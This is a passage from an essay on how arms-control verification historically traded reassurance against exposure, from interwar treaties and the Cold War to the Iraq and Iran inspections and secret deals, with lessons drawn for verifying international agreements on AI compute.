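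Aircraft and armies were harder to watch from outside. Factories that built civilian aircraft could switch to military ones, and conscription let a country expand its army quickly. Inspectors could have checked limits on both, as Allied officials had done in Germany under the Treaty of Versailles. Even the French, who wanted to be strict with Germany, admitted that this supervision had worked. But Britain would not accept inspection, because its stocks of war material had fallen dangerously low and it relied on other countries not knowing. American officials feared that inspections would reveal too much to Japan about the defences of the Philippines.

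Britain's objection only partly fits the model, in which inspection is dangerous because it can help the monitoring state win a conflict. British ministers also worried that French inspectors would discover that Britain's promise to help defend France against Germany was worth little. Inspection can therefore weaken an alliance as well as help an enemy. The naval treaties were easy to monitor, but Germany and Japan still abandoned them in the 1930s after political changes at home.

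Satellites later let rivals monitor missile silos, as spies had let them monitor battleships. In 1964 the United States proposed freezing the numbers of certain missiles, bombers and missile defences, with extensive on-site inspections. The Soviet Union refused. American officials privately doubted that they could accept their own proposal, because inspections might reveal details of American warheads. The SALT I agreement of 1972 needed no inspectors because its negotiators limited silos and submarines, which satellites could count, rather than the missiles themselves.

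Coe and Vaynman credit satellites, but other things had changed too. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, note that American intelligence had already identified the main Soviet space-launch facilities by 1962. But it had trouble telling Soviet space rockets from military missiles, because both used the same boosters and launch sites. By the early 1970s the military missiles stood in hardened silos, and analysts could tell the two apart. The Soviet Union also had less reason to object to limits than in 1964, when a freeze would have left it well behind in numbers. SALT I is consistent with the model, but we cannot conclude from it that better monitoring made the difference.

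Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, recounts that in early 1963, during talks on banning nuclear tests, Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States asked for seven. Inspectors were most needed for underground tests, because seismologists could not always tell a test from an earthquake and someone would have had to visit the site of a suspicious tremor. The Soviet Union regarded compulsory visits as a cover for espionage. The two sides also disagreed about procedures and treaty language, and the treaty they signed later that year did not cover underground tests.

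The difference between three and seven inspections mattered. Suppose that five of 50 unexplained tremors a year were secret tests, and that inspectors chose which tremors to investigate at random. They would visit at least one of the tests 28% of the time with three inspections and 55% of the time with seven. A seismologist could calculate these chances but not say which was good enough. Daley argues that three and seven were both political judgements about how much uncertainty a government should accept.

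The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 is the best evidence that states can ease the trade-off between reassurance and exposure. It eliminated land-based intermediate-range missiles, which were small, mobile and hard for satellites to follow. In the first round of talks, from 1980 to 1983, the United States called for inspections "anytime, anywhere". As a deal became more likely, American officials realised that Soviet inspectors would have the same right to enter American plants. Critics in Washington called this inspection plan the "Fruit Loops" proposal, because it would have let Soviet inspectors into a breakfast-cereal factory.

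One Soviet plant made both the SS-20, which the treaty would ban, and the SS-25, which it would allow. The two missiles had identical first stages. Opening every canister that left the plant would have exposed the secrets of the permitted missile, so the Americans developed an X-ray device for the factory exit that could check the dimensions of the second stage without opening the canister. Even this caused quarrels, and Russian officials later complained that its images were a few centimetres larger than the parties had agreed.

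Soviet leaders had meanwhile concluded that much of their secrecy did more to spare the military embarrassment than to protect the country from attack. At a Politburo meeting in August 1986, the head of the general staff objected that inspections would expose the weakness and disorganisation of Soviet divisions in Europe, and the political leaders outvoted him. This episode supports Coe and Vaynman's theory but also makes it harder to test. If new leaders can decide that inspections once thought dangerous are harmless, the severity of the trade-off depends partly on politics.

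Official statements about inspections can also mislead. The United States sometimes proposed inspections it would not have considered safe for itself, confident that the Soviet Union would refuse and look unreasonable. An official who dislikes a treaty for some other reason may cite the risk of espionage because it is the most respectable objection.

### What the 40% figure means

Coe and Vaynman studied the contest over Iraq's weapons, the great-power rivalry before the Second World War, and the Cold War. They calculate that the arms races in these settings account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over the past two centuries.

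The 40% figure measures how large these rivalries were. It does not mean that the trade-off caused that share of the world's military spending, or that safer inspections would have saved the money. States would have spent some of it under any realistic agreement, and some went on forces that they did agree to limit. Coe and Vaynman chose the settings for variety, not at random, so we can infer little from them about the other 60%. Their more cautious view is that severe trade-offs are common enough to explain a substantial part of the failure to control arms, because they appeared at least sometimes in each setting.

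### Where data centres fit

Vaynman and Volpe use two properties to explain why the trade-off is worse for some technologies than for others. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military uses from civilian ones, and it determines how much monitoring a deal needs. Integration is how widely armed forces and the economy use the technology, and it determines how much else inspectors would see. They applied this scheme to 24 technologies, some of which changed category over time.

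| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell military from civilian** | Long-range missiles since about 1970: few obstacles to a deal | Warships and aircraft: deals that rely on intelligence or restricted inspections |
| **Hard to tell military from civilian** | Production of nuclear material: deals with intrusive inspections | Drones, cyber weapons and biotechnology: a "dead zone" with almost no deals |

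Nuclear plants are open to inspection because they are isolated, so a visitor learns little about the country's other forces. Inspectors have to go inside because the same plant can make reactor fuel or bomb material. In 1967, West German officials worried that the Soviet Union would use international nuclear inspectors to spy on industrial secrets, but they did not mention wider military secrets.

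Satellites show how a technology can move into the dead zone. The superpowers agreed in 1967 not to station nuclear weapons in orbit, and American officials thought they could verify compliance with their own intelligence. By the late 1970s satellites had many more uses, and a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it. Three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed.

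Vaynman and Volpe expect the same outcome for AI. They argue that military and civilian AI will look alike and that states will not show each other algorithms they use throughout their armed forces and economies. They are extrapolating, since their study excluded technologies that serve only as components of weapons or aids to them, such as microprocessors. Their argument also concerns attempts to separate military AI from civilian AI. A cap on training compute for all models would not require that distinction, because it would apply to civilian companies too.

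Coe and Vaynman note that between the world wars, the great powers could have banned the manufacture of all mechanised vehicles, including civilian ones, and relied on espionage to check compliance. The ban would have been easier to verify but very expensive. Forbidding more ordinary computing would likewise make an AI agreement more expensive, but inspectors would have to ask fewer awkward questions about what a data centre is doing.

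Daley places data centres between missile silos and biotechnology laboratories, because outsiders can see a large cluster but not what it is doing. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) relies on one analysis, which found that outsiders could detect a facility with computing power equal to 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. But it provides little information about deliberate concealment, and one study cannot establish the smallest facility that outsiders could find. One cluster may serve researchers, businesses, spies and soldiers, so an inspector who checks what it has been doing may learn about all of them.

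As a test case, Daley imagines an agreement that lets the United States and China keep developing AI but requires each to tell the other in advance about any training run above a certain amount of compute. To check a declaration, a monitor might want to know how many chips a site has, how they are connected, how busy they are and what they are running. The monitor would then also learn how fast the country could mobilise its computing, where the bottlenecks were and which sites did military work. Daley adds that a state which expects a lead in AI to become permanent would have no interest in declaring its training runs in advance.

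A complete halt would reveal less about progress than Daley's agreement, since a state that complied would only report that it had done no large training runs. Under Daley's agreement, an honest declaration tells the rival that a new model is coming and roughly how large it will be. The race models discussed earlier suggest that sharing this information can be dangerous when the race is close. But a halt needs better detection. Coe and Vaynman observe that a limit of zero nuclear weapons needs closer monitoring than a limit of 100, because one hidden weapon matters more when nobody else has any. Similarly, a hidden training run would matter most if everyone else had stopped.

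### When better monitoring means better spying

In *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021), Jane Vaynman shows why better technology may not help, even though it finds more violations. A new tool's effect depends on whether it works from outside, whether the inspected state can tell what it collects, and whether it makes hiding easier.

Small satellites let states check more without anyone's permission, and they reveal nothing that ordinary spying would not. They can also make inspections less risky, because there is little harm in telling inspectors the location of a base that anyone can already see in commercial satellite photographs.

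AI also improves outside monitoring by searching far more images and signals than human analysts could. But when states use it to process what inspectors collect, the inspected state no longer knows which facts are safe to reveal. The monitor could reassure it by explaining how the AI works, but that would give away the monitor's own secrets. Vaynman says this situation lacks "demonstrable control" over information, and on balance she expects AI to make agreements less likely. Some of her reasons are dated, such as how easily image classifiers could be fooled at the time, but the uncertainty about what AI can infer has grown.

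Daley applies this to data centres. Even if each report reveals only compliance, a series of them might show how often a laboratory runs experiments. Records of faulty chips might show how reliable a country's computing is. An analyst could combine either with satellite images and data on electricity use, hiring and publications. The inspected state also has to consider what a rival's future AI might find in data the rival collects today.

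In the worked example, if better AI analysis raises unaided detection from 0.5 to 0.79, the states can make a deal without inspectors. If it raises what inspectors can detect, it helps the states meet the transparency requirement. But if it also doubles what each unit of detection gives away, from 0.5 to 1, a deal that was possible before no longer is. Whether better AI makes agreement easier therefore depends on which of these three quantities it raises fastest, and nobody has measured that.

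Daley thinks domestic politics can make the problem worse. A state that fears spying restricts what inspectors may see. Domestic opponents of the agreement cite the uncertainty this leaves to demand stricter checks, which increase the fear of spying. He compares this with the test-ban debate, in which some opponents emphasized every theoretical way to disguise an explosion while supporters stressed how difficult that would be. Both sides had real technical arguments, but neither based its standard of proof on the science.

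### Can states verify without revealing secrets?

People who favour international control have a good reply to all this. They propose checks that settle one question and reveal little else. Lawfare describes the simplest version, in which one state runs an agreed program on its private data and shows its rival only the result, with proof that it used the right program and data. The two countries could then verify compliance with a treaty without exchanging secrets.

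In the model, this would reduce g, and any value below about 0.63 leaves room for a deal in the worked example. Critics are right that every check leaks something, but they have not shown that the leaks are always large enough to rule out a deal.

The INF Treaty is the best precedent, since rivals actually used the X-ray device. Inspectors also had equipment that distinguished missile types by the neutrons they emitted. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that trained experts can independently check the physical measurements such tools make, and that there is no comparable way to detect the harm an AI system might do before it occurs. The precedent is therefore more useful for limits on compute than for limits on capability.

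A more modern method is confidential computing, in which a chip runs a program in a sealed area that the machine's operator cannot read, and can confirm which program ran. According to *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026), the method has spread from ordinary processors to the graphics chips that run AI, and Microsoft already offers a commercial service based on it. The paper also warns that a protected program's outputs can reveal more than its users intended.

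The technique has had at least one trial close to this purpose. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) reports that the UK AI Security Institute used it in a pilot of confidential safety evaluations with Anthropic and OpenMined, an organisation that develops privacy software. The participants wanted the pilot to succeed, and it did not test whether the protection would survive an attack by a government.

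Businesses that use confidential computing mostly want protection from their cloud provider. A treaty would need the technology to resist the inspected state, which would have the chips in its own buildings and could study them with all the resources of its intelligence services. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes the gap between the commercial technology and one that could resist such a state as substantial but narrowing.

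Both countries would also have to trust the chips. A state might suspect that a chip designed in a rival country contained a hidden way to spy on it, while the rival might suspect tampering. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a way to reduce this reliance by repeating some of the work elsewhere. An operator would declare what its chips had done, and a data centre that both sides trusted would run part of the work again and report only whether the results matched. But this data centre would need the code, which is among the most sensitive things an AI developer has, so the states would have to trust the data centre instead of each other's chips.

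Two designs from June 2026 are meant to avoid processors that both sides must trust. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording the data that enters and leaves a cluster, to provide evidence that nobody has run undeclared work on it. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (2026) describes a system that operators could add quickly to existing data centres, using network taps, repeated computation and physical monitoring. It would replace some of these with zero-knowledge proofs, which show mathematically that a statement is true without revealing anything else, "if and when they become viable". Until then, even this design, which is meant for early use between rivals, would depend on methods that leak more information.

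Researchers have begun to measure leakage directly. Daley cites recent work that reduced it in six narrowly defined verification tasks, but notes that this does not show a whole inspection system could withstand a hostile state. The cryptographic weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI reported in December 2026 are another reason for caution, since a government may wonder how long today's protection will keep its records secret.

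Even perfect protection would apply only to the sites and chips that inspectors knew about. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), which proposes building such checks into AI chips, explains that verifying nearly all the significant work in a data centre could show that the centre had done nothing significant in breach of the rules. To be confident about a whole country, a rival would still need chip inventories and its own intelligence, and both would reveal more than whether the country had followed the rules.

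The technology is promising enough to test now, before governments commit to positions. Egel and Vaynman (2021), in *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy*, write that American and Soviet scientists ran joint experiments on monitoring nuclear tests, and that both governments changed their views of what the instruments could do. Another international group of scientists spent two decades developing methods that later became part of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. Daley thinks AI needs something similar on a much shorter schedule, with each side testing what a system detects, what information it leaks and how soon it gives a warning. *How to Catch a GPU* leaves out the hardest part of that work, which is how the United States and China would each confirm that the other was enforcing the rules at home.

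## Inspectors, spies and attacks in Iraq and Iran

Iraq and Iran both admitted international inspectors, and the United States later attacked both. Neither could retaliate on a comparable scale, so the two cases show what can happen when a state accepts inspections while facing a much stronger enemy. Only some of what went wrong could also happen between great powers.

### Iraq's secret disarmament

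In April 1991, after an American-led coalition had driven Iraq out of Kuwait, the UN Security Council passed Resolution 687. It forbade Iraq to have nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, or missiles with a range above 150 kilometres. A new UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) would check the missiles and the chemical and biological weapons, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) would check the nuclear programme. The Arms Control Association explains that Iraq had to prove that it had disarmed. The resolution tied the end of sanctions to disarmament, and the Council could back it with military force.

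Iraq accepted these terms under duress and began by breaking them. Pauly (2025), in *The Art of Coercion*, reconstructs its decisions from captured recordings of Saddam Hussein's meetings and from the recollections of Mahdi Obeidi, who ran Iraq's research on centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. According to Obeidi, Saddam ordered the centrifuge work to resume right after the ceasefire. When the resolution threatened renewed force, he changed his mind and had officials destroy the banned stocks. They did so secretly and also destroyed many of the records. Hussein Kamil, Saddam's son-in-law, told them to declare only what the inspectors already knew. The aim was to make Iraq's false declarations true before anyone could disprove them, but the secrecy and missing records left Iraq with no convincing evidence that it had disarmed.

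To hide its uranium enrichment, Iraq had workers strip its main centrifuge laboratory to the frame, remove the topsoil and build a replica with no detectable traces of enriched uranium. In September 1991, Iraqi officials trapped inspectors in a car park because the inspectors had found documents about nuclear weapons. An article in The Foreign Service Journal (2010) says a favourite Iraqi tactic was to delay inspectors for an hour or two while staff "cleansed" a site. Saddam expected, at worst, more sanctions and some limited strikes in response.

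The inspectors still achieved a great deal. They oversaw the destruction of 48 long-range missiles and about 690 tonnes of chemical agents. At Al-Atheer, where Iraq had researched bomb design, Saddam let the inspectors demolish eight buildings rather than admit what the buildings were for. By 1993, Obeidi thought the inspectors had effectively taken away Iraq's means of building a nuclear weapon.

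The largest remaining secrets came out in August 1995, when Kamil fled to Jordan and talked to inspectors and American intelligence. Iraq had filled missile warheads with biological agents, and after invading Kuwait it had started a crash programme to build a nuclear bomb. Officials in Baghdad quickly packed up the documents they had been hiding, locked them in a henhouse on Kamil's farm and hinted that inspectors should look there.

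In 2004, a CIA review concluded that this clumsy episode had been a genuine attempt to come clean, and that large-scale concealment had ended in 1995. But foreign analysts at the time concluded that Iraq confessed only when caught. UNSCOM began investigating how the regime hid things, and asked to enter more military sites and Saddam's palaces.

After the 2003 invasion, the American-led Iraq Survey Group searched the country for weapons. According to Coe and Vaynman's summary, it found that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction and had suspended its programmes by 1996, but that Saddam planned to restart them once sanctions ended and had kept the experts he would need. Inspectors had therefore spent years looking for weapons that no longer existed, although their suspicion of Saddam's intentions was reasonable.

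### Spies on the inspection teams

Saddam's suspicion of the inspectors was reasonable too, because the United States was running a covert campaign to overthrow him. According to Coe and Vaynman, the CIA infiltrated the inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters. In January 1999, American officials acknowledged to reporters that US spies had worked undercover on the UN teams.

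By then the inspections had collapsed. In March 1997 Secretary of State Madeleine Albright had called for a change of government in Iraq and rejected the view that sanctions should end if Iraq met its obligations on weapons. Saddam told his advisers that they could have sanctions with inspectors or without them. He also complained that Iraq had done almost everything the UN had asked, saying, "We have nothing; not even one screw." On 5 August 1998 Iraq stopped cooperating. In October Congress made overthrowing Saddam's government official American policy. Iraq briefly resumed cooperation in November under threat of attack, but the inspectors left on 16 December, just before four days of American and British air strikes.

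Four years later, as an American invasion force gathered, Iraq let inspectors back in. Hans Blix, who led them, recalled an "almost frantic" Iraqi effort to find evidence and provide people to interview. The inspectors began destroying missiles that exceeded the permitted range by about 30 kilometres, and in March 2003 the IAEA reported no sign of a revived nuclear programme. The United States invaded that month. Shortly before, President George W. Bush publicly told Saddam to leave the country, but said privately that American forces would go in even if he left.

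### Was Iraq hiding weapons or protecting Saddam?

Coe and Vaynman argue that Iraq obstructed inspectors because it expected the United States to exploit what they saw. As evidence, they note that almost all the obstructed visits involved Saddam's palaces or the Special Security Office, which guarded him. In the captured recordings, officials discuss whether the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime.

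This evidence is ambiguous because the office that guarded Saddam was also in charge of hiding the weapons programmes. An inspector who questioned its staff about missiles could learn how to reach Saddam, and an official who blocked the interview could be protecting either secret. The dates help separate the two motives. Until 1995 Iraq had real programmes and records to hide, and early cheating explains much of its behaviour without any fear of assassination. From 1996 it had little left to hide except its security arrangements, so Coe and Vaynman's explanation fits those years best.

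The Iraq Survey Group's findings support them on the weapons, but the group thought Saddam also wanted Iran to believe he might still be armed. *Beware of Dog*, an article in a student journal, makes a similar case from the FBI's interrogations of him. But Pauly found no new support for this in the recordings, and a ruler who was bluffing had little reason to hand over a large store of documents kept in a henhouse. Saddam may have welcomed Iran's uncertainty without deliberately causing it. The Foreign Service Journal adds that he thought the Americans must already know he had disarmed, which would have made further proof seem pointless.

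Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer offers another explanation in *Cheater's Dilemma*. When a government has cheated, each honest disclosure exposes an earlier lie and raises more suspicion. Iraqi officials also feared that Saddam would punish them for revealing too much, even when he had authorised disclosure. The reaction to Kamil's revelations fits this account well. It also fits a simpler explanation based on habit, since officials who had spent four years misleading inspectors could not easily become believable witnesses.

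The return of inspectors in 2002 is the hardest episode for Coe and Vaynman's argument to explain. Saddam gave inspectors wide access while an army was preparing to invade, when information about his security was most dangerous to him. The war happened anyway, although Coe and Vaynman claim that without the trade-off between transparency and security, Iraq would have accepted full inspection and there would have been no war. Their argument can still explain why the inspections of the 1990s left so much doubt, but by 2003 the larger problem was that the US government wanted Saddam gone.

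### The assurance dilemma

Pauly generalizes this problem. A threat meant to change what a state does has to come with a promise, which he calls coercive assurance, that the state will escape punishment if it complies. Steps that make the threat more believable often make the promise less believable, and this is the assurance dilemma. For example, an army on the border shows that an attack is possible, but it also suggests that the threatening state has already decided to attack.

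A small inequality makes the point. Let h be the harm of the punishment and c the cost of complying. Let q be the chance of punishment if the state defies the threat, and r the chance if it complies. The state should comply only if

(q − r) × h > c.

Suppose punishment would do a state 100 units of harm and compliance would do it 20. If the chance of punishment is 50% after defiance and 10% after compliance, complying reduces the expected harm from punishment by 40 units, so the state complies. Now suppose a military build-up raises these chances to 90% and 75%. The threat is far more credible, but the state defies it because complying now reduces the expected harm from punishment by only 15 units, less than the 20 units of harm from compliance itself.

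Studies cited by Pauly put the success rate of American threats at between 18% and 31%, depending on how one counts. He thinks many threats fail because the target lacks assurance that it will escape punishment if it complies, and he gives several reasons for this. The coercer might only be pretending to bargain. It might use the same sanctions to enforce several demands, so that meeting one brings no relief. Its allies or legislature might punish the target even if the coercer's leader wants to stop. The concession itself might also reveal something that makes the coercer angrier or more ambitious.

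Iraq met all of these. The United States did little to reassure it, and some American officials may not have wanted to. Pauly accepts that from 1998 the demand for Saddam's removal was itself an obstacle, since few rulers will give up power to avoid being overthrown. He also counts the return of inspectors in 2002 as a test that his theory fails.

Libya is his best example of a coercer solving the problem, at least for a time. In 2003 British and American officials negotiated in secret, kept out people who might have wrecked a deal, and showed the Libyans how much they already knew about Libya's nuclear programme. Muammar Qaddafi could then admit to the programme without revealing much new, and he gave it up. Eight years later, American and British air power helped rebels overthrow him.

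### Iran's bargain and the wars that followed

Iran made a similar bargain four years after Qaddafi's fall. In the 2015 nuclear deal with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China, it accepted limits on its nuclear programme and closer inspection in return for sanctions relief. Pauly notes that Iran entered negotiations only after the threat of an Israeli strike had receded. The Obama administration also separated the nuclear sanctions from its complaints about Iran's missiles and foreign policy, so that Iran could get sanctions relief by making concessions on its nuclear programme alone.

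President Trump withdrew the United States from the deal in 2018 and restored the sanctions, although inspectors had reported that Iran was keeping to the limits. Iran then exceeded those limits. In February 2021 it stopped applying the rules that gave inspectors wider access, and the agency could no longer monitor the workshops that made centrifuges. Iran later enriched uranium to 60%, which needs little further enrichment to reach the 90% that weapons designers prefer.

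The dates below come mainly from the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026). On 12 June 2025, the agency's board found that Iran was violating its obligations by failing to cooperate over undeclared nuclear material. Israel attacked Iran the next day, and the United States bombed three Iranian nuclear sites on 22 June. The agency withdrew its inspectors for their safety, and Iran passed a law suspending cooperation with the agency on 2 July.

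In September 2025 Iran and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) agreed in Cairo on a procedure for resuming inspections. On 20 November the IAEA's board asked Iran to report the locations and quantities of its enriched uranium, and the same day Iran declared the Cairo agreement terminated. Nuclear inspectors normally ask for this information, but Iran's government expected more air strikes, and the reports could also serve as a list of targets.

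Iran and the United States held indirect talks in Geneva on 17 and 26 February 2026. The agency's head, Rafael Grossi, attended to advise on verification. Two days after the second session, the United States and Israel attacked Iran again and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Whatever the reasons for the attack, Iranian officials could cite it as a recent case in which negotiating had not protected them.

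In June the two governments signed a 14-point memorandum on ending the war, Reuters' *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026) reported. Grossi said it required Iran to admit inspectors, but Tehran insisted on keeping key sites closed until a final deal, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA says US-Iran deal gives inspectors access to Iran*.

The bombed sites were still closed to inspectors in November. Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*, reported that inspectors had visited only the undamaged Bushehr power plant in the previous quarter. The United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" and said there was no technical obstacle to inspection. Iran's envoy, Reza Najafi, replied that the accusation reversed cause and effect and blamed the victim, according to *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA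 inspections amid continued military threats* (2026), a report by Iran's state-run Press TV.

### Did inspection data help Iran's attackers?

Since June 2025, Iranian officials and state media have accused the agency of passing information to Israel, including the names of nuclear scientists. Iran's more recent complaint was milder. Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed while it is* (2026) reported that Iran had written to the agency about an American reward of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear programme, and had asked the agency to ensure that nobody "disclosed, misused or exploited" what inspectors learned. The agency maintains that Iran's duty to accept inspection continues in all circumstances. It has urged Iran to consider "technical and gradual measures" to bring inspectors back, and Grossi has repeatedly said that nobody should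 ever attack nuclear facilities.

No public evidence shows that confidential inspection data guided the strikes, and the attackers had other sources. An Iranian opposition group exposed the enrichment site at Natanz before inspectors first went there, Western intelligence services found the one at Fordow, and Israeli agents stole a large collection of nuclear documents in 2018. Inspectors were due to make their first visit to another enrichment plant, at Isfahan, on the day the strikes began, but had to cancel. Iran says that this plant came under attack. If so, inspectors could not have told the attackers where it was, because the agency still does not know its exact location.

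A leak may not have been necessary, because an inspection agency can help an attacker without doing anything improper. For years the agency had published regular reports on how many centrifuges Iran was running and how much uranium it had enriched. These reports let other governments judge whether Iran was keeping its word, but they would also have helped anyone planning an attack. The finding of 12 June 2025 may have been even more useful, since it gave Israel a public justification the day before it struck.

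The attacks badly damaged or destroyed Iran's three known working enrichment plants, which inspectors could not have done. But they also made Iran's enriched uranium harder to track. Just before the war, the IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, and inspectors had verified all but 8 kg of it. This would be enough for as many as ten bombs if Iran enriched it further. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* judges that the stockpile probably survived the 2025 strikes, but the IAEA can no longer say how much is left or where it is.

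### Which lessons apply to nuclear-armed equals

Saddam most feared that inspectors would help a foreign power overthrow him, a danger that depended on Iraq being weak. An inspector in a Chinese or American data centre might learn how to sabotage it, but neither government could use what its inspectors saw to overthrow the other without risking nuclear war. Inspection between equals can also be mutual. American and Soviet inspectors visited each other's missile plants, and either side could have ended the visits if the other abused them, whereas Iraq and Iran had no inspectors at American sites.

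Pauly observes that the stronger a coercer is, the easier it is to believe its threats and the harder it is to believe its promises. Between equals, threats are harder to believe and promises are easier. China, for example, could reasonably doubt that the United States would bomb its data centres for breaking an agreement on AI, but could be fairly sure of not being bombed if it complied. China would be less sure of its safety if it thought the United States was close to a decisive strategic advantage, because accepting limits might then leave China as exposed in a few years as Iraq was in 1991.

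Other lessons from Iraq and Iran apply to strong countries too. One is that punishments need to end when the behaviour that prompted them ends. The United States kept its chip export controls out of the September 2026 talks on AI incidents. If Chinese officials expect the controls to continue whatever they concede on AI, the controls give them no reason to concede anything. Sanctions stopped influencing Saddam for the same reason. A president who wanted to trade the controls for limits on AI would also have to convince Beijing that the next president would keep the bargain, and the US withdrawal from the Iran nuclear deal in 2018 makes that harder.

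Great powers would also use inspections to spy. UNSCOM depended heavily on experts and intelligence lent by governments, while its successor employed its own staff. Coe and Vaynman suggest an independent inspectorate could ease the trade-off by reporting only whether a state was complying. They add that this works only if both sides trust the inspectorate to be impartial, and two great powers would each suspect the other of recruiting the inspectorate's staff as spies.

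A state that had secretly started a superintelligence project before signing an agreement would face the same choice as Iraq in 1991. It could confess, and its rival might ask what else it was hiding, or it could shut the project down quietly and never be able to prove that it had. A treaty could make confessing safer by letting states correct their opening declarations without penalty for a fixed period, though cheats could use that time to hide things. Proving a shutdown is harder for AI than for missiles, because inspectors can watch a crew cut up a missile, but someone who deletes a model in front of them may have kept a copy. Verifying what a state does with its chips would be easier than verifying that it has given up a model it has already trained.

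## Why rivals make secret agreements

Negotiators often keep their talks secret until they have a deal, as they did with Libya in 2003. Leaders sometimes also hide the terms after agreeing on them.

A secret agreement lets a leader make a concession that allies or opponents at home would block if they knew of it. It also lets the leader give way without appearing to, and protects spies if the deal rests on something they discovered. Suppose a deal is worth 10 to a leader who would lose 15 in political support by conceding openly. The leader will refuse to concede in public, but can expect to gain by conceding in secret if the chance of exposure is below two in three. Exposure may lose the leader more support than an open concession would, because by then officials have usually lied about the deal. If the loss is 30, the chance of exposure has to be below one in three.

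The other drawbacks appear later and often affect other people. Legislators and voters cannot judge terms they have not seen. A new leader may not know what a predecessor promised, or may feel free to ignore it. Excluded states may suspect a deal and imagine something worse than the truth. Secret deals can also collapse when they leak. Carnegie and Carson mention in *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare* that in 1975 Brazil secretly agreed to cancel its order for German nuclear reprocessing plants in return for American arms and security guarantees. Brazil abandoned the deal after the American press found out.

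Three better-known agreements lasted longer:

| | Germany and the Soviet Union, from about 1921 | United States and Soviet Union, 1962 | United States and Israel, 1969 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Hidden terms** | Germany trains with forbidden weapons on Soviet soil | American missiles leave Turkey in exchange for Soviet missiles leaving Cuba | Israel neither tests nor declares nuclear weapons, and Washington stops pressing it to give them up |
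| **Kept from** | The wartime Allies, the German parliament and public | Turkey, Italy, Congress and the US vice president | Arab states, other possible nuclear powers and the public |
| **How long the secret lasted** | Until newspapers exposed part of it in 1926 | Until 1989 | The press reported the weapons in 1970, but Israel has never declared them |

### German rearmament on Soviet soil

The Treaty of Versailles banned Germany from having an air force, tanks or poison gas. Allied inspectors could look for them in Germany but not in Russia, where the German army set up a flying school at Lipetsk, a tank school near Kazan and a gas-testing site called Tomka during the 1920s. The Red Army gained training and technology in return. Both countries were also hostile to Poland, which lay between them.

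In December 1926 the *Manchester Guardian* exposed part of the arrangement. Philipp Scheidemann, a former chancellor, denounced it in parliament, and the German government fell the next day. But exposure changed little, because the former Allies had come to value reconciliation with Germany more than strict enforcement. Within two weeks of the first newspaper report, they even agreed to withdraw their inspectors, and the schools stayed open until 1933.

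The schools trained only a few hundred Germans, but those men helped Germany build its air force and tank divisions quickly once it rearmed openly in 1935. Six years later, Germany used both to invade the Soviet Union. An agreement that limited AI training only within the countries that signed it would leave a similar gap, because a signatory could train its models in the data centres of a partner that had not signed.

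### The missiles in Turkey

Officially, the Soviet Union withdrew its missiles from Cuba in return for an American assurance not to invade the island. According to the National Security Archive's *The Cuban Missile Crisis Cover-Up* (2022), Robert Kennedy, the president's brother, also promised Soviet ambassador Anatoly Dobrynin on 27 October 1962 that American Jupiter missiles would leave Turkey. He said the removal would take four or five months, and that announcing it would tear NATO apart.

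The American promise to remove missiles from Turkey depended on Soviet silence, and the Americans avoided putting it in writing. When Khrushchev mentioned the missiles in a private letter, Robert Kennedy handed the letter back. On 30 October, Dobrynin told Moscow that the president had confirmed the understanding but wanted no mention of a link to Cuba (Dobrynin, 1962, *Telegram from Soviet Ambassador to the US Dobrynin*).

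Only nine American officials knew about the secret agreement, according to Burr and Nuti in *The Jupiter Missiles and the Endgame of the Cuban Missile Crisis*. The others had to carry out the policy without knowing its purpose, and some State Department officials argued for delaying it. Washington told Turkey and Italy, which also had Jupiters, that it was replacing an obsolete weapon with submarines carrying Polaris missiles. This was a good cover story because it was partly true. The Jupiters were obsolete and easy to attack.

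Many people guessed that there was a deal anyway. In January 1963 Henry Kissinger, then a Harvard professor, visited Rome and found that "almost everyone" he met suspected one. Some pointed to the American deadline of 1 April, which a routine replacement of old missiles did not explain. President Kennedy and his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, denied a deal when Italy's prime minister asked about one. McNamara and Secretary of State Dean Rusk also denied it to Congress.

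The United States removed its missiles from Turkey by the end of April 1963, slightly later than promised. Khrushchev had already given up his missiles in Cuba, and Kennedy could easily have denied the promise because it was secret and unsigned. But Khrushchev could still have embarrassed Kennedy by revealing the trade, which gave Kennedy a reason to keep the promise.

The deal helped end the most dangerous crisis of the Cold War, which is the strongest argument for secret diplomacy. It also misled people for 26 years about how the crisis had ended. They could conclude that Khrushchev had backed down in return for very little, and that firmness would work again. Vice President Lyndon Johnson, who became president in November 1963, was not told about the promise. If the withdrawal had taken a year longer, it would have depended on him.

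### Why a state may hide another's cheating

When Prime Minister Golda Meir visited Washington in September 1969, President Nixon secretly agreed to keep Israel's nuclear status hidden. The two countries were friends, and their secret concerned a danger to everyone else. The United States had already concluded that Israel had a nuclear weapon and would not give it up. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which allows only five states to have such weapons, had opened for signature a year earlier and was still fragile. That summer Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, had told him that "public knowledge is almost as dangerous as possession itself".

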